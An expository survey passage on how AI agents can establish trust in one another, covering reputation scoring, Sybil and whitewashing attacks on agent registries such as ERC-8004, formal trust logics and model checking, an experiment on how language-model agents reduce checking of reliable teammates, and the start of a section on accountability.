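Adding counts in this way assumes that the reports are independent. If two reporters repeat what a third told them, the buyer counts the same deliveries twice. The buyer also needs an opinion of every reporter, but in a large network it has never met most of them.

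Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina dealt with this in *The EigenTrust Algorithm* (2003), which they wrote for file-sharing networks. Each agent $i$ rates each partner $j$ by its satisfactory dealings minus its unsatisfactory ones, replaces negative results with zero, and divides by the total so that its ratings $c_{ij}$ add up to 1. The algorithm then computes a score for everyone in rounds. In each round, an agent's new score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each weighted by the rater's current score:

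$$t_j^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + \alpha\,p_j$$

The rounds continue until the scores settle. The term $p_j$ gives a fixed share of weight to a few agents that everybody trusts from the start, and $\alpha$ sets the size of that share. Without this term, a ring of agents that rate only one another would keep all the weight that reached them.

EigenTrust removes the need to know each reporter, but its scores add up to 1 across the whole network. They rank agents rather than estimate probabilities, so the buyer agent cannot compare them with 0.8. EigenTrust also divides each agent's ratings by their total, which discards the amount of experience behind them. An agent that has dealt with only one carrier gives it a rating of 1, whether it has used that carrier once or a thousand times.

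### Fake customers and fresh identities

Suppose the logistics firm opens accounts in the names of invented customers, and these accounts report twenty successful deliveries. A buyer agent that adds the reports to its own record has 28 successes and 2 failures. Its estimate rises to $29/32$, or about 0.91, and it delegates because its expected gain is now 10.6 dollars. If the real chance of success is still 0.75, the buyer loses 5 dollars on average. Four fake successes would have been enough to make it delegate, since they raise the estimate to $13/16$, or about 0.81.

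Security researchers call creating many identities for such a purpose a Sybil attack. Discounting stops the attack if the buyer gives no weight to unknown reporters, but then the buyer can't benefit from honest strangers' reports either. A patient attacker can also build credibility by filing accurate reports for a while.

An agent can also use a new identity to escape a bad record, which is called whitewashing. Under the beta estimate, an agent with two successes and eight failures has an estimate of 0.25. If it comes back under a new name, its estimate is 0.5. Whitewashing raises the estimate of any agent whose failures outnumber its successes.

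The obvious defence is to trust newcomers less. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this with players who meet repeatedly and can easily change their names. A good deal of cooperation survives if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players until they have earned a reputation. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium (a stable set of strategies from which no player gains by departing) can sustain significantly more cooperation. So as long as names are easy to change, honest newcomers suffer because they might be returning cheats.

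Newcomers also face these dues under the buyer's calculation. With a base rate of one half, a newcomer passes the 0.8 threshold after four straight successes. If the buyer lowers the base rate to 0.1 to make whitewashing pointless, the newcomer needs eight straight successes, and it has to find customers for those jobs while its estimate is still too low for this kind of order.

The central result on Sybil attacks is in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman. They consider functions that take the network of ratings as input and return a score for each agent. They call such a function symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are. They prove that no symmetric function can resist Sybil attacks, apart from trivial ones such as the function that gives every agent the same score. In the proof, an attacker creates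 a copy of the whole network, with one fake agent for every real one and the same ratings among the fakes. A symmetric function must give the fake copy of the best-rated agent the same score as the original, so even an attacker who started with a low score now controls an identity with the highest score.

The solution is to treat some agent differently from the start. Suppose every chain of ratings starts with the buyer agent. A chain's value is the product of its ratings, and an agent's score is the value of the best chain that reaches it. If the buyer rates the café's agent 0.9 and the café's agent rates the booking agent 0.8, the booking agent scores 0.72. The buyer can reach the twenty invented customers only through the booking agent, so none of them can score above 0.72. Their praise can't raise the booking agent's score either, because a chain that passes through them and back to the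 booking agent is worth no more than the original one. Cheng and Friedman proved that functions of this kind resist Sybil attacks. But an honest agent that no chain reaches gets no score, and different buyers see different scores. EigenTrust's pre-trusted agents are a similar starting point, although colluders can still recirculate some of the weight that reaches them.

The other remedies restrict new identities or penalize misconduct. An entry fee makes whitewashing unprofitable if a new name costs more than an agent gains by cheating, but it also deters honest firms that can't afford it. Alternatively, a trusted office can issue each participant one free name that the participant cannot replace. Under a staking scheme, the booking agent deposits money that it forfeits if it fails. The deposit has to exceed what the agent could gain by cheating, and somebody has to judge whether the agent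 failed.

### Agent cards and the ERC-8004 registries

Agents that meet through today's protocols usually have less information about each other than a count of past successes. A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that Google developed and later gave to the Linux Foundation, lets agents find each other and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its capabilities, skills and address. The card is a self-description, so if the booking agent's card offers guaranteed Friday delivery, the buyer learns what the logistics firm promises but not whether it kept earlier promises. Company registries don't necessarily add that information. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) examined Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore registry, which stores agent cards, controls access and keeps audit logs, and found no reputation scores and no checks that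 agents can do what their cards claim.

Within one company this may be tolerable. A2A assumes that the two agents already trust each other, according to De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for the case where they don't. It runs on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, and defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and points to a file that describes it.
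- The reputation registry stores feedback from those who have used the agent.
- The validation registry would hold the results of independent checks, for example by parties that rerun a job and lose a deposit if they report falsely.

The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. The validation registry was still missing in May, when *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) finished collecting data on three blockchains. Base is one of the three, and its documentation, *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*, lists contracts only for identity and reputation.

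Ethereum's *ERC-8004* loosened its rules for feedback between draft and deployment. In an intermediate draft, scores ran from 0 to 100, and a reviewer needed a signed authorisation from the agent under review, which the agent would normally give when it accepted a task. In the deployed version, any address can rate any agent except its own, with almost any number and two free-text labels. The authorisation would have kept out strangers who want to ruin a competitor's score, but the logistics firm could still have authorised its own invented customers. The draft acknowledged that Sybil attacks remained possible and predicted that others would build systems to rate the reviewers.

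### What the registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and every piece of feedback on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026.

| Xiong and colleagues' findings | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
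| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged records are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents are placeholders. Only small shares declare a service, and even these are a generous measure of activity because a declared service may not work. Nearly 99,000 agents have a usable description, but they share only 14,530 different texts, and the fifty most common texts cover 77 per cent of those agents.

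The feedback would be hard to use even if all of it were honest. The beta estimate needs successes and failures, but these records contain percentages, response times and revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, records labelled "review" mix a five-point scale with a hundred-point one. On Base, all 2,946 records labelled "trade" have the value 0. This could mean that every trade failed, but it more likely means something else, and the buyer agent has no way to find out what.

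Few reviewers can show that they were customers. Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made the kind of payment used by x402, a payment protocol for software agents. Only 6.2 per cent had, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the feedback. The check misses anyone who paid another way, but it is also lenient because it counts a payment to anyone.

Manipulation is therefore cheap. The registry's summary function returns a plain average, and scores have almost no limits, so one record can move the average anywhere. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Limiting scores to 100 would only partly help, because among agents rated on a hundred-point scale, the median agent on each blockchain needs just one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90. In the delivery example,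 the four fake successes that change the buyer's decision would cost the logistics firm about 22 cents on Ethereum and one cent on Base.

The amount of manipulation is less certain. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if the same account had supplied their first funds, directly or through intermediaries. This would catch the logistics firm's invented customers, but it could also catch strangers who got their first funds from the same exchange, or one company that openly runs several monitoring accounts. The flagged shares are therefore better read as shares of suspicious reviewers. Some groups with a common funder moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and labels, which supports the suspicion. Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged records raised its score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by a median of 9 on BNB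 Smart Chain.

Two earlier studies look only at Ethereum. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, which their owners registered within 7.7 hours on launch day. By April, 628 of them had received feedback, 980 records in total. One address had written 645 of these records, nearly all under labels for trust or for whether the agent was online, and Liu attributes the pattern to automated monitoring. Unlike a crowd of fake customers, this is a single visible account rating 576 agents. The monitor may be honest, but the buyer agent can learn from its ratings only that the booking agent responds, not that the chairs arrive.

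Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, reanalysed Liu's dataset, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation. They found that only 18 agents had feedback from more than one address, so a buyer could not have compared two reviewers' opinions of the other 610 rated agents. They also counted 67 agents with a declared service, or 0.7 per cent, whereas Xiong and colleagues found 3 per cent for Ethereum as a whole. The populations differ, since the 10,000 launch-day registrations include many that a few owners made in bulk.

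A newer count suggests that growth has not solved the problem. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), since updated with data to 1 September 2026, found 530,266 registrations on sixteen blockchains and 505,567 pieces of feedback. The feedback came from 21,872 addresses, and one address wrote all the feedback on the Gnosis blockchain. On BNB Smart Chain, some 265,000 addresses registered little more than one agent each, which could be a few people using many throwaway accounts. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each. Limiting the number of agents per address would not affect the throwaway accounts, and requiring proof that each owner is a distinct person would not affect the bulk registrations. Shen and colleagues say that registration fees would not stop bulk registration either, but this seems wrong if the fee is charged for each agent.

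The repairs that Xiong and colleagues recommend correspond closely to the theoretical escapes. Replacing the average with a median would make a single extreme rating harmless. But an attacker who can create as many reviewers as there are honest ones controls the median too, so Xiong and colleagues also propose limits per funder, stakes, and feedback that refers to a real payment. Payments don't prove that customers are real, because the logistics firm could pay itself through its invented customers and lose only the fees. Something similar has already happened with x402. Shen and colleagues traced 2,544 payments made on a single day in December 2025. The payments moved 103,687 dollars, at least 42 per cent of which was the same money passing from one account to the next.

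### When the agent behind a record changes

Even when the record is honest and plentiful, using the beta estimate to predict future behaviour assumes that $p$ stays fixed. This assumption is roughly true for a carrier that keeps the same vans and drivers. But the operator of a language-model agent can replace the model, rewrite its instructions or connect different tools overnight, and any of these can change the chance of a punctual delivery. The registration file in the ERC-8004 draft has no field for the model or its instructions. An owner can also sell an identity, and Shen and colleagues note that the accumulated feedback goes with it to the buyer.

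In the forum thread on *ERC-8004*, a developer who had written another Ethereum standard objected that these agents never produce the same output twice, so a rating gives no assurance to someone who buys the agent. The beta estimate already allows for a mix of successful and failed deliveries, so variation alone doesn't make the record useless. The record loses its value when the agent's chance of success changes and nobody tells the buyer.

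A long record makes such a change more expensive to discover. Suppose the booking agent has 100 successes and no failures, and then its operator switches to a cheaper model that always misses the deadline. The estimate stays above 0.8 through the first 24 failures, so the buyer keeps ordering until the twenty-fifth failure and loses 2,000 dollars. Jøsang and Ismail's system can give old evidence less weight, for example by multiplying all earlier counts by 0.9 after each delivery. The 100 successes then count about as much as ten, and the buyer stops after two failures, having lost 160 dollars. But the estimate can then never rise above $11/12$, or 0.92, however good the agent is. A buyer that stands to gain 20 dollars and lose 400 needs an estimate of 0.95, so it would never delegate.

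The operator could instead start a new record after every change. Honest operators would then return to 0.5 each time they improved their product and have to build trust again like newcomers, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about changes. Some changes would go unrecorded anyway, because the logistics firm may not know when its supplier has altered the model.

The records of different agents are also less independent than they look. If fifty booking agents run on the same model, an update can make all of them worse on the same day, so a buyer that spreads its orders among them gains little protection. A shared model can also justify a starting estimate above 0.5 for a new booking agent, if the buyer can verify that its model, instructions and tools are the same as those of a proven agent. Agent cards and registration files are not enough to verify this, because they contain only the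 operator's own claims.

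## Checking whether trust holds, in models and in running agents

A buyer agent with too few past deliveries to go on could try to predict what the booking agent will do. One way is to describe both agents mathematically and use a model checker to compute whether trust holds in that description. Another is to run real agents together and see how much they rely on each other.

### Computing trust in an investment game

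*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) presents PRTL* (probabilistic rational temporal logic), which assigns a number to each of two of Castelfranchi and Falcone's conditions for trust, the trustee's ability and its willingness.

Their running example is an investment game. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice withholds her money, both keep what they have. If she invests it with Bob, he turns the combined 15 dollars into 40. He then either shares, which leaves each of them with 20, or keeps everything. If Bob is selfish, he keeps the 40 dollars. Alice can foresee this, so she withholds. Now suppose Bob cares about Alice's trust, so that gaining it is worth 5 dollars to him and losing it costs him 20. Sharing is then worth 25 dollars to him and keeping everything is worth 20, so he shares, and Alice does better by investing.

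Huang and colleagues build their model in layers, starting with a stochastic game, which is defined by a set of states, the actions open to each agent in each state, and the probability of each next state once everyone has acted. They then give each agent some goals and one intention at a time. In their example, Alice's goal is to be either passive, investing with probability 0.3, or active, investing with probability 0.9. Bob is either an investor, who wants long-term profit, or an opportunist. His intention, either to share or to keep, determines his action. Each agent sees the other's actions but not the other's goals or intentions.

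A preference function fills this gap with probabilities. It is one agent's estimate, before any evidence, of another agent's hidden goals and intentions. Bob starts out thinking that Alice is active with probability 2/3. If she then invests, he updates this by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\frac{2}{3}\times 0.9}{\frac{2}{3}\times 0.9+\frac{1}{3}\times 0.3}=\frac{0.6}{0.7}=\frac{6}{7}$$

The model also sets Bob's intentions. As an investor, he intends to share if he believes with probability above 0.7 that Alice is active, while as an opportunist he always keeps the money. Since 6/7 (about 0.86) is above 0.7, Bob the investor shares whenever Alice invests.

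Alice doesn't know this rule. She thinks Bob is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist. She thinks an investor would share with probability 3/4 and an opportunist never would.

PRTL* can now express how far Alice trusts Bob with a task $\psi$, here that his next action is to share. Competence trust uses the best intention open to Bob. For each history of the game that Alice considers possible, the checker finds the highest probability of $\psi$ that any of his permitted intentions could give, and it averages the results according to Alice's beliefs. Disposition trust uses only the intentions that Bob might really adopt, and takes the worst of them. The formula for disposition trust of at least $q$ is true if

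$$\sum_{\rho}\text{be}_{\text{Alice}}(\rho)\times\min_{x}\Pr(\psi\mid\rho,x)\;\geq\;q$$

where $\rho$ runs over the histories, $\text{be}_{\text{Alice}}(\rho)$ is Alice's belief in each, and $x$ runs over the intentions that Bob might adopt after it. Once Alice has invested, the calculation has only two cases:

| Bob's goal | Alice's belief | Chance of sharing under his best permitted intention | Chance of sharing under the intention he adopts |
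|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Opportunist | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

Competence trust is 1 because Bob can share regardless of his goal. Disposition trust is 1/2, so the formula is true for $q = 0.5$ and false for $q = 0.6$.

Alice's belief that Bob will share is lower, at $\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{3}{4}=\frac{3}{8}$, because it uses her guess about his rule, while disposition trust uses his real rule, which she cannot see. If she invests, she gets 20 dollars if Bob shares and nothing if he keeps the money. If she withholds, she gets 10. At 1/2 she has no reason to prefer either option, but at 3/8 the expected return from investing is only 7.50 dollars, so she should withhold. Huang and colleagues concede that it might be more natural to use Alice's preference function here, which would lower disposition trust to 3/8. They kept the simpler definition because PRTL* can also describe what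 Bob believes about Alice's trust in him, and using Alice's preferences would then require preferences about preferences.

Taking the worst intention also means that a rare intention can determine the level of trust. Suppose that Bob the investor shared 99 times in 100 and kept the money once. Keeping would then be one of his possible intentions, so Alice's disposition trust would fall from 1/2 to 0. Huang and colleagues advise modellers to give agents intentions that are certain, or close to it. That would be hard to do for a language model, because such models usually pick their output at random, and few actions have a probability of exactly zero.

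### Why no algorithm can check the whole logic

Huang and colleagues proved that checking PRTL* formulas is undecidable, even for formulas that concern only one agent's beliefs. This means that no algorithm can check them correctly in every case. An agent's belief depends on everything it has observed so far, and that history can grow without limit. If Alice and Bob play repeatedly, Bob may assign a new probability to Alice being active after each round. An ordinary model checker can stop once it has examined every state of the game, but a PRTL* checker may have to examine infinitely many beliefs even if the game has only a handful of states.

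The proof relies on an older result about probabilistic automata, which are machines that read a string of symbols and move at random between a finite number of states. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether some string would make it finish in an accepting state with at least a given probability. Huang and colleagues show how to turn any such machine into a multi-agent system. An algorithm for PRTL* would therefore solve the automata problem too, so no such algorithm can exist.

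They then identified three restricted versions of the logic that an algorithm can check:

| Version | Main restrictions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| BPRTL* | Formulas look only a fixed number of steps ahead, and nest trust inside trust only to a fixed depth | In EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard |
| PRTL₁* | Formulas may say "always" and "until", but only about one agent's trust and without nesting. Intentions may not depend on beliefs. Trust may depend on which states the agent considers possible, but not on their exact probabilities | PSPACE-complete |
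| PQRTL₁* | Formulas only describe how probable it is that an agent eventually becomes certain of something true, and that thing must stay true | Polynomial time |

In the last column, polynomial time means the work grows moderately with the size of the model. A PSPACE problem needs only a moderate amount of memory, but every known algorithm for the hardest ones takes exponential time. An EXPTIME problem may need exponential time no matter which algorithm is used.

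The restrictions exclude a lot. For example, PRTL₁* could not include Bob's rule, because his intention depends on his beliefs about Alice. Huang and colleagues consider BPRTL* the most practical version to build a model checker for, but they left that for later work. BPRTL* would suit the delivery example fairly well, since a Friday deadline limits how far ahead anyone has to look.

They also mention that the problem becomes decidable if agents forget old observations. They wanted to add forgetting anyway, because people remember recent experiences better. A language-model agent with a limited context window already forgets in this way, so the size of the model being checked is likely to be a bigger obstacle than undecidability.

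### Trusting what an agent can do and has promised to do

Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems*, distinguish typical trust, which rests on past behaviour, from actual trust, which rests on what the trustee can do in the present state of the system. They start from a delivery vehicle that has completed all its earlier jobs but should not be trusted with the next parcel because its battery is low. Their approach avoids both probabilities and hidden intentions.

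In slightly simplified notation, agent $i$ trusts a group of agents $\Gamma$ to bring about $\varphi$ under these conditions:

$$T_i(\Gamma,\varphi)\quad\text{if and only if}\quad K_i\,\langle\!\langle\Gamma\rangle\!\rangle X\varphi\ \text{ and }\ \varphi\in\bigcap_{j\in\Gamma}I_j$$

The part $\langle\!\langle\Gamma\rangle\!\rangle X\varphi$ means that the group has a joint action that makes $\varphi$ true in the next state, whatever everyone else does. $K_i$ means that agent $i$ knows this, so it must be true in every state that $i$ cannot tell apart from the present one. $I_j$ is the set of goals that agent $j$ has publicly declared, and $\varphi$ must be in this set for every member of the group.

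This kind of trust requires a guarantee. In the delivery example, the buyer agent cannot trust the booking agent alone, because a late payment could lose the slot. Herzig's minimal logic led to the same result. But actual trust also applies to groups, so the buyer agent can trust the booking agent and the payment agent together if both have declared the delivery as a goal and can jointly ensure it. If the van can break down in the model, the buyer agent cannot trust even the pair. Akintunde and colleagues prove that adding an agent to a group can remove trust in the group, because the new agent may have declared the opposite goal.

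They apply the definition to a standard puzzle in which a sender transmits one bit to a receiver over an unreliable channel. The sender trusts the receiver to acknowledge the bit as long as the receiver can always get an acknowledgement through. If the channel can block the acknowledgement, the trust does not hold, even if the model lists acknowledgement among the channel's declared goals.

One weakness of the definition is that it doesn't require the trustee to know which action will work. Suppose that exactly one of two carriers has a free van on Friday, and neither the buyer agent nor the booking agent knows which. The buyer agent knows that one of the two bookings would get the chairs delivered, so the definition counts this as trust, even though the booking agent can only guess. Akintunde and colleagues note that a stronger definition could require this knowledge, but they leave it aside.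 They also consider only the next step, and leave plans with several steps to future work.

Unlike with PRTL*, an algorithm can always settle the question. The problem is $\Delta_2^P$-complete, so an algorithm could solve it in polynomial time if it could call on a solver for NP problems (those whose solutions are easy to check once found). Akintunde and colleagues expect existing software such as the model checker MCMAS to handle it, but they had not yet tried this on a realistic system.

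*Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah, 2023) had earlier expressed a similar idea in Event-B, a method in which engineers start with a rough model, add detail in stages, and prove at each stage that the new version still satisfies the earlier one. In the paper's example, a user wants a vehicle to deliver 5 kilograms of groceries. The rough model lists which vehicles can do which tasks. The next stage adds whether the user knows what a vehicle can do, and the last adds whether the vehicle has committed to the job. An event called "trust" records that a user trusts a vehicle with a task, and it can occur only if all these conditions are met.

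They specified that no agent may trust itself with a task and that every user must have at least one vehicle to trust for every task. The Rodin software proved automatically that the "trust" event preserves both properties. The proofs show that the program will not record trust in violation of its rules, but the table of abilities is an input, and a wrong entry for a vehicle's capacity would pass unnoticed. The event also only adds records, so if a vehicle's battery runs down after the user has decided to trust it, some other part of the program has to withdraw the trust.

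Both versions replace the trustee's intention with a public declaration. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah defend this on the grounds that full access to another agent's intentions would violate its privacy and the normal separation between programs. Using a declaration also makes the definition usable with language-model agents, which can easily declare a goal. But the definition doesn't require the declaration to be true, so a booking agent that declares punctual delivery as its goal and then books the cheapest carrier still satisfies it. In the published models, nobody checks whether agents act as they declared.

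### Model checkers that take trust as an input

Jamal Bentahar, Nagat Drawel and their colleagues have gone furthest in building software that checks trust formulas automatically. Their models contain trust from the start. In the logic of Bentahar, Drawel and Sadiki (2022), in *Quantitative Group Trust*, each agent stores a list with one value for every other agent. From the buyer agent's present state, another state counts as accessible if the system can reach it and the buyer agent's stored value for the booking agent is the same there. The degree of trust in the booking agent about $\varphi$ is then a simple fraction:

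$$\frac{\text{accessible states in which }\varphi\text{ is true}}{\text{all accessible states}}$$

The count excludes the present state. If the chairs have arrived in three of four accessible states, the buyer agent trusts the booking agent to a degree of 75 per cent.

This avoids the infinite beliefs of PRTL*, but the result depends on how finely the modeller describes the world. Suppose the fourth state is "the van broke down", and a more careful modeller splits it into four: a flat tyre, a dead battery, an engine fault and a crash. The degree of trust falls from 3/4 to 3/7, or 43 per cent, although the van is no less reliable. The buyer agent therefore should not compare this number with the 0.8 threshold it derived from its payoffs. Giving each state a probability, as Huang and colleagues' model does, would prevent the drop.

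These logics are more useful for questions about groups. In *Formal verification of group and propagated trust in multi-agent systems*, Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues (2022) distinguish trust that everyone in a group holds, trust that the members hold by combining what each knows, and trust that passes along a chain. They illustrate the combined kind with doctors who have each worked with a radiologist only a few times but together have seen enough to judge the radiologist's diagnoses. For chains, Bentahar and colleagues show that if a patient trusts a physician to some degree about the physician's trust in a radiologist, then the patient trusts the radiologist to some degree. They conclude only that this degree is above zero, so they disagree less than it seems with Bergstra and Burgess, who denied that trust passes along a chain at all.

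Akintunde and colleagues object that it is unrealistic to assume the trust relations are known in advance. The objection is fair if the buyer agent wants to know whether to trust the booking agent, because somebody has to fill in the stored values first. It has less force for a designer who wants to know what would follow in a large system if its agents trusted one another in a given pattern.

Checking such systems takes a lot of computation. For systems made of several programs running side by side, the problem that Bentahar and colleagues study is PSPACE-complete in the size of the programs. *Model checking combined trust and commitments in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), which adds commitments between agents and includes an industrial case study, reports the same complexity. The problem is hard because the number of joint states multiplies with every agent. Ten agents with ten local states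 each have ten billion joint states, and a realistic model of a booking agent would need far more than ten local states.

Reputation systems are more promising to check because their rules are short and public. *A Formal Framework for Modeling Trust and Reputation in Collective Adaptive Systems* (2016) proposes checking whether a given number of malicious agents could ruin an honest agent's reputation through false feedback, and whether an agent could come to trust another without enough good experiences of its own. For example, a model of the ERC-8004 registry's plain average could be exact, and a checker would soon find that a single extreme rating can skew it.

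### Reading trust from what an agent pays to check

A language-model agent has no short public rule of this kind. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) instead measured trust through behaviour, by charging agents to check each other's work. An agent that declines to pay is relying on its teammate to be right. This fits the idea that trusting someone means not questioning whether they will do what one needs.

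Four agents, A, B, C and D, play a survival game. Each receives an arithmetic puzzle, and the team needs all four answers to form a password. An agent can see who has endorsed an answer to another agent's puzzle, but it cannot see the answer. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see a puzzle and solve it independently, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score.

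A, B and C all run on the model under test. D follows a script, which let Chen decide exactly when it would be wrong. The others can only infer that D made a mistake, for example when someone else solves D's puzzle and gets a different answer, or when a volunteer dies.

Some models check more than others by temperament, so a raw count would not measure trust. Chen compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasons normally within a game but carries nothing over to the next. The difference between the two shows how the history of earlier games affects checking. Chen tested six models:

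| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, D always right | Checks per game, D wrong in game 1 only | Share of checks aimed at D, no memory | Share of checks aimed at D, D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
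| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

Four of the models checked far less after several games with a reliable D. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, and its small drop could be due to chance. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is unclear because Chen describes its drop as statistically significant in the main text but not in the appendix.

When D failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a much larger share of their later checks at D. The two Claude models kept spreading their checks over the whole team. Chen reports that models checked much more often after an early failure than with a reliable partner, but Sonnet made 2.2 checks per game in both cases.

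The samples are small. Chen ran five series of games with a reliable D and ten series for each pattern of failures, compared with at least fifty separate games for each memoryless baseline. Chen treats comparisons between models as descriptive only.

A harder problem is that most of the drop in checks seems to come from models checking their own copies less. Multiplying the checks per game by the share aimed at D suggests that Opus went from about 1.2 checks on D per game to about 0.2. That accounts for only about 1 of the 3.5 checks per game that it stopped making. The rest had been aimed at teammates that were copies of Opus. GPT-5.1 hardly checked D even without memory, so almost all of its drop was in checks on its own copies. The result therefore shows growing reliance on a team more than trust in one proven partner.

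Memory may also help the agents coordinate. One Opus agent wrote that everyone had been escaping in a single round, and a shorter game leaves fewer rounds to check in. Chen argues that agents that had merely learned to save coins would have saved them regardless of D's record. The results for Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro support this, since all three checked more after D had failed. Sonnet's results support it only partly, because its total checks per game rose from 2.2 to 2.9 when D failed in games 4 and 5 but hardly changed under the other patterns of failure.

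Chen also varied when D made mistakes. When D was wrong in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at D in the games that D got right. When D was wrong in games 1 and 5, the figure was 24 per cent. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. An agent that counted failures would react about equally to both patterns, and one that gave more weight to recent events would react more strongly to the failures in games 1 and 5. Chen's explanation is that the agents carry a compressed story from game to game, and two failures in a row fit the story that D is unreliable.

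The total number of checks was almost the same for both patterns, so the timing of the failures affected the target of the checks more than their number. The effect also depends on when the cluster comes. When D failed in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed 27 per cent of its checks at D, a smaller share than when D's failures were scattered. That average includes the three games before D's first mistake, which lowers it.

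GPT-5.1 earned the most coins under every pattern and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest. In the games with failures, 99 per cent of Flash's deaths occurred because nobody had volunteered, compared with 68 per cent for GPT-5.1. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. The conclusion is sound where delay is harmful, as it is by design in this game. When a buyer agent is about to make a large, irreversible payment, the risk is acting too soon, and Flash's habits might do better.

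The scores do not show that forming trust raises earnings, either. When D was always right, GPT-5.4-mini earned 3.44 coins per game, more than Opus (3.39) or Sonnet (3.08). Both Claude models cut their checking far more than GPT-5.4-mini, which had never checked much.

### From a model to a running agent

Huang and colleagues' value of 1/2 is exact because they wrote Bob's rule themselves. Nobody has such a rule for a language-model agent. The company that trained the model has its weights, but no one knows how to condense those billions of numbers into a list of goals, intentions and transitions that a checker could go through. Akintunde and colleagues suggest that their approach can extend to systems in which a neural network handles perception and a conventional program chooses the actions, but in a language-model agent the network usually chooses the actions too.

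Tests could supply the missing numbers. If the booking agent picks the punctual carrier in 90 of 100 test orders, the true rate probably lies between about 0.83 and 0.94. A modeller could put this range into a stochastic game and compute the chance that the chairs arrive. The whole range is above the buyer agent's threshold of 0.8, so if the carrier and the payment agent never failed, the buyer agent could delegate. But the result applies only to orders like the test orders, and only until the firm changes the agent.

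Another option is to assume nothing about the language model and verify the software around it. Suppose the payment program releases money only after the carrier has confirmed a Friday slot. Even if the formal model allows the booking agent to take any action, a model checker can prove that no payment leaves without a confirmation. This guarantee applies to the running system, provided that the program matches its formal model. It reduces what the buyer agent has to trust the booking agent to do, but it cannot show that the booking agent will find a carrier.

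Chen's experiment, by contrast, tests real language models, and because Chen wrote D's script, Chen can compare how much the models relied on D with how reliable D was. But it shows their conduct in only one game, with arithmetic puzzles and a fixed price for checking. A model that stops checking D after a few good games may keep checking a carrier. Chen also accepts that the number of checks does not reveal what the model believes. Finally, the experiment measures the trustor, but a buyer agent deciding whether to delegate needs to know about the trustee.

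Even a perfect proof or test helps an agent only if the agent has access to the results. Genco (2024), in *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust*, gives the example of someone who trusts a program from its official website but not a pirated copy with identical code. This is not irrational, since the person may be unable to tell that the two are the same. Genco adds that a mathematical proof gives an agent a reason to trust only if the proof is available and the agent can understand it. The buyer agent would therefore need the proof or test results, and also evidence that the booking agent now answering its messages is the one that was proved correct or tested.

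## What it means for one agent to be accountable to another

Evidence about the booking agent helps the buyer agent before it delegates. Once Friday has passed and no chairs have arrived, the buyer agent needs a way to find out what happened and have the problem put right.

If the buyer agent is the account-taker, it may demand an account from the booking agent and impose a remedy, but only within their agreed domain. For example, it may ask about its chairs but not about the booking agent's other customers. Cranefield and Oren cite Jonathan Fox's view that an institution that must answer questions but faces no consequences is accountable only in a soft sense.

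The process has three phases, which they take from the public-administration scholar Thomas Schillemans. In the information phase, the booking agent reports what it did. In the debating phase, the buyer agent questions the report, perhaps asking why the booking agent did not look for another van when the first one broke down, and the booking agent defends or corrects its account. In the judgment phase, the buyer agent decides whether the conduct was acceptable and chooses a remedy. There are four kinds:

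- Redress corrects the failure itself, for example by getting the chairs delivered on Saturday.
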